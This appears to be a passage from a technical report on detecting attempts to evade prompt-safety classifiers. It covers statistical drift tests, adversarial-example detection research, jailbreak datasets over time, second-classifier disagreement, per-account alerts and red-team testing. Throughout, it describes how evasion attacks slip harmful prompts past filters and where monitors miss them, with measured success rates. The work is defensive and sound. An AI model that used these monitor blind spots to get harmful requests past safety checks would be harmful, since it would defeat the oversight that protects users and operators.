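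For Llama Guard 3, which the attack had not targeted, individual scores were much more informative than the KS test on their distribution. The model scored 18 of the 22 prompts above 0.5. Their average score was 0.77, compared with 0.05 for the reference traffic. Yet its monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs, probably because there were so few prompts. Unless a stream repeats them, 22 prompts can fill at most 22% of a window of 100 scores and 11% of a window of 200. At the 5% significance level, the usual KS limits on the gap between the two cumulative distributions are 19 percentage points for windows of 100 and 14 for windows of 200.

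The experiment shows how evasion can defeat a score monitor, but it doesn't provide a reliable detection rate. All 40 runs used the same 22 prompts, so they were not independent. The software's limit on text length also removed the altered part of four prompts. DeBERTa scored those four between 0.75 and 1.00, so its monitor missed a change that included several obviously harmful prompts. In the main benchmark, the same monitor detected prompts altered by this type of attack, but each stream contained 300 of them.

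### The dispute over statistical detection

An input crafted to get a misleading score from a classifier may still have an unusual embedding. Researchers have debated since 2017 whether two-sample tests can detect such inputs. Most of this work uses adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) reported encouraging early results in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They used a statistical test to compare batches of adversarial and ordinary inputs from three datasets, including handwritten digits. For most datasets and models, the test needed only 50 adversarial inputs to detect them in all 200 repetitions. One attack required at least 100, and the test could not detect adversarial digits made to deceive decision trees.

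Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the experiment with a different attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. MMD failed on CIFAR images even with a sample of 10,000. The setting favoured the test, because the suspect sample was either entirely adversarial or entirely natural. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. Rabanser and colleagues later detected simple adversarial images in bulk, but explicitly did not claim to protect against worst-case attacks.

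Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the 2017 failure and proposed three changes to the test:

- They computed similarity partly from the classifier's internal features, because a standard Gaussian kernel on pixels does not concentrate on the differences that matter.
- They tuned the kernel for power on part of the incoming data.
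- They replaced random shuffling with a method that allows for dependence between inputs. An attacker may make many versions of one image, and the ordinary test then gives too many false alarms.

With 500 images per set, the modified test had the highest detection rate of the methods compared on six attacks. Another experiment used images designed to deceive both the classifier and a fixed version of the test. The full test still detected these images, and 61% of them deceived the classifier, compared with 100% of ordinary adversarial images.

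These results are compatible with the 2017 critique, which showed only that a generic kernel could fail. The remaining difficulty is that an operator may have only a few adversarial inputs, mixed with many ordinary ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a method that combines two new statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, measures the change in how widely the inputs' features are spread. The second measures how much an image's features vary when random noise is added. The table shows how often several tests raised an alarm for a batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images.

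| Test | All adversarial | 60% | 40% | 20% | None (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified MMD of Gao and colleagues | 83% | 34% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| MMDAgg, which combines several kernels | 100% | 99% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 78% | 6% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |

The modified MMD test raised alarms about as often when 20% of the images were adversarial as when none were. Variance discrepancy did best on mixed batches but was easy to evade. When the attacker targeted both the test and the classifier, variance discrepancy's detection rate on batches of ten adversarial images fell from 100% to 19%, while USAD's fell only to 82%. USAD detected every batch of 30 such images.

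Evasion is harder to detect in a prompt filter's traffic. In the shared-wording example, evading prompts made up 0.1% of traffic, not 20%. If the required sample grows with the inverse square of that share, a test as good as variance discrepancy would need about two million prompts, or two days of traffic. Ordinary variation over two days could easily hide the signal, and Zhou and colleagues warn that benign shifts may also trigger their test. An image attack that makes only tiny changes may leave behind the unstable features they look for, but a person can completely rewrite a prompt in ordinary language.

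### Jailbreak prompts over ten months

The dataset of Piet and colleagues shows how a detector performs as attackers' habits change. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. For 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers used 76 templates from a public website and simulated which were popular each day based on changes in users' votes. The timeline is therefore partly reconstructed rather than recorded from what people sent to one service.

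The miss rate rose to 5.5% for a detector that nobody updated. Piet and colleagues compare this rise to the drift found in malware detection. They also tested retraining the detector each week on its own labels for that week's prompts. The table gives catch rates for the period after the first month, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
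| Retrained weekly with true labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

Retraining worked without new human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most of them correctly. Retraining was less reliable when the detector started with only one week of labelled data. In that case, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained.

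Self-training is risky when attackers try to evade the detector, because if a harmful prompt passes, the detector labels it harmless and may learn to pass similar prompts. Piet and colleagues also tried two automated attacks absent from the training data. Of the prompts that obtained a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 10% from one attack and 14% from the other. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector, so someone who tested prompts against it directly could probably evade it more often.

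### Disagreement with a second classifier

A second classifier can reveal evasion because a prompt that one model wrongly scores as safe may not get a safe score from another. Leong tested this on 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe. When the second model was a local classifier, he raised an alarm if its score differed from DeBERTa's by more than it did on 95% of clean prompts. When it was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model from OpenAI, he raised an alarm if GPT-4o-mini scored the prompt at 0.5 or above and DeBERTa scored it below 0.5.

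| Second classifier | Evasions detected | Alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 of 49 | about 5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 of 49 | about 5% |
| Either of these two | 48 of 49 | between 5% and 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41 of 49 | 0.7% |

Text-Moderation detected more evasions than Llama Guard did, even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa and was trained on some of the same data, so the second classifier didn't need a different design. Strange text alone doesn't explain the alarms, because the comparison with Llama Guard raised an alarm on only 12% of prompts with random suffixes of the same length.

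If the example filter blocked every prompt on which the classifiers disagree, a 5% alarm rate would mean about 50,000 blocked prompts a day, and even 0.7% would mean about 7,000. The operator can monitor the disagreement rate instead. Suppose a second classifier normally disagrees with the filter on 0.7% of traffic and detects 84% of evading prompts. If 1,000 evading prompts start arriving each day, the disagreement rate rises to about 0.78%. A test at the 5% level detects this rise 80% of the time with about 170,000 inputs per window, or four hours of traffic, even though the flag rate barely changes. The operator could also run the second classifier on a random tenth of the traffic and wait ten times as long.

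This protection weakens if the attacker has access to both models. Leong tested such an attack on two versions of a classifier saved at different stages of training. Of 13 prompts that both versions originally scored as unsafe, the attack got 6 past both. He notes that a better implementation might succeed more often. Another attack, which also tried to keep the two scores close, failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of models but on only 3 of 10 with another.

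The second classifier can also fail to give a score if its output limit is too low, because some models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts, and the software recorded a default score instead. Half of o3's scores were valid at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 tokens for harmful prompts altered by the attack. An operator should count missing scores as failures, since otherwise the hardest prompts may appear to be safe.

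### Repeated attempts from one account

Distribution tests usually ignore the sender and order of inputs. An account-level alert uses both, so it can detect the failed attempts that precede a success. For example, if the operator reviews any account with five flagged prompts in a day, an evader whose attempts each have a 5% chance of passing will reach that limit before the first success 77% of the time.

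Such an alert can cause few false alarms. If 20,000 harmless users each send 50 prompts a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them at random, about one user every nine days will reach five flags in a day. In practice, some users get far more false positives than others. A toxicologist whose prompts the filter flags 10% of the time would reach the limit on more than half of days, so the alert should lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

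An evader can avoid the alert by spreading attempts over many accounts or by developing the prompt offline on a private copy of the classifier. Users who copy a jailbreak from a public website may have no failed attempts, but the operator can still look for the same unusual wording across accounts.

### Reports of outcomes

Outcomes can reveal misses without the filter's score. Suppose one missed prompt in 100 eventually leads to a report from a victim, another company or the police. If daily misses rise from 500 to 1,500, reports will rise from about five a day to 15. That increase is easy to detect, but the reports may arrive weeks later, and many harms will never be reported.

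A language model's answer is available much sooner than a ground-truth label. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that starts with prompts that received a harmful answer. It separates the jailbreak text from the request, adds that text to each of ten known harmful requests, and checks which ones a small language model answers. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

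This method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had obtained harmful answers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the two unfamiliar attacks, it caught 51% and 79% of such prompts, four to six times as many as the self-trained detector did. It can recognise new wording because it tests what the wording does. But it is designed for reusable jailbreaks and can miss a prompt written for a single request. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also raise about 9,900 false alarms a day in the example filter's traffic, twice as many as the filter itself does. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find possible new attacks for analysts to examine.

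### Planned attempts to evade the filter

An operator can also ask people to try to get harmful prompts past the filter. The testers know that their prompts are harmful, so every prompt that gets through is already labelled as a miss. They can search for weaknesses before real attackers use them, whereas a drift monitor can detect a problem only after the traffic changes.

Results depend heavily on which attacks testers try. Leong's automated attack got 47 of 100 prompts past DeBERTa, but rewording by a language model succeeded on only 1 of 30, and attacks based on known templates succeeded about 1% of the time. A team that tried only the last two methods would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness. Small tests are also imprecise. With one success in 30, the true success rate could be as high as 17%.

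The operator can also use the successful prompts in an injection trial of the monitors. The operator should keep some of these prompts out of the filter's training data, to test later whether retraining fixed the weakness or only taught the filter to recognise particular prompts.

A planned test can't show how many real users have already found the same weakness. To investigate that, the operator can search stored traffic for prompts with similar embeddings and label the closest matches, including those that the filter passed with scores near zero.
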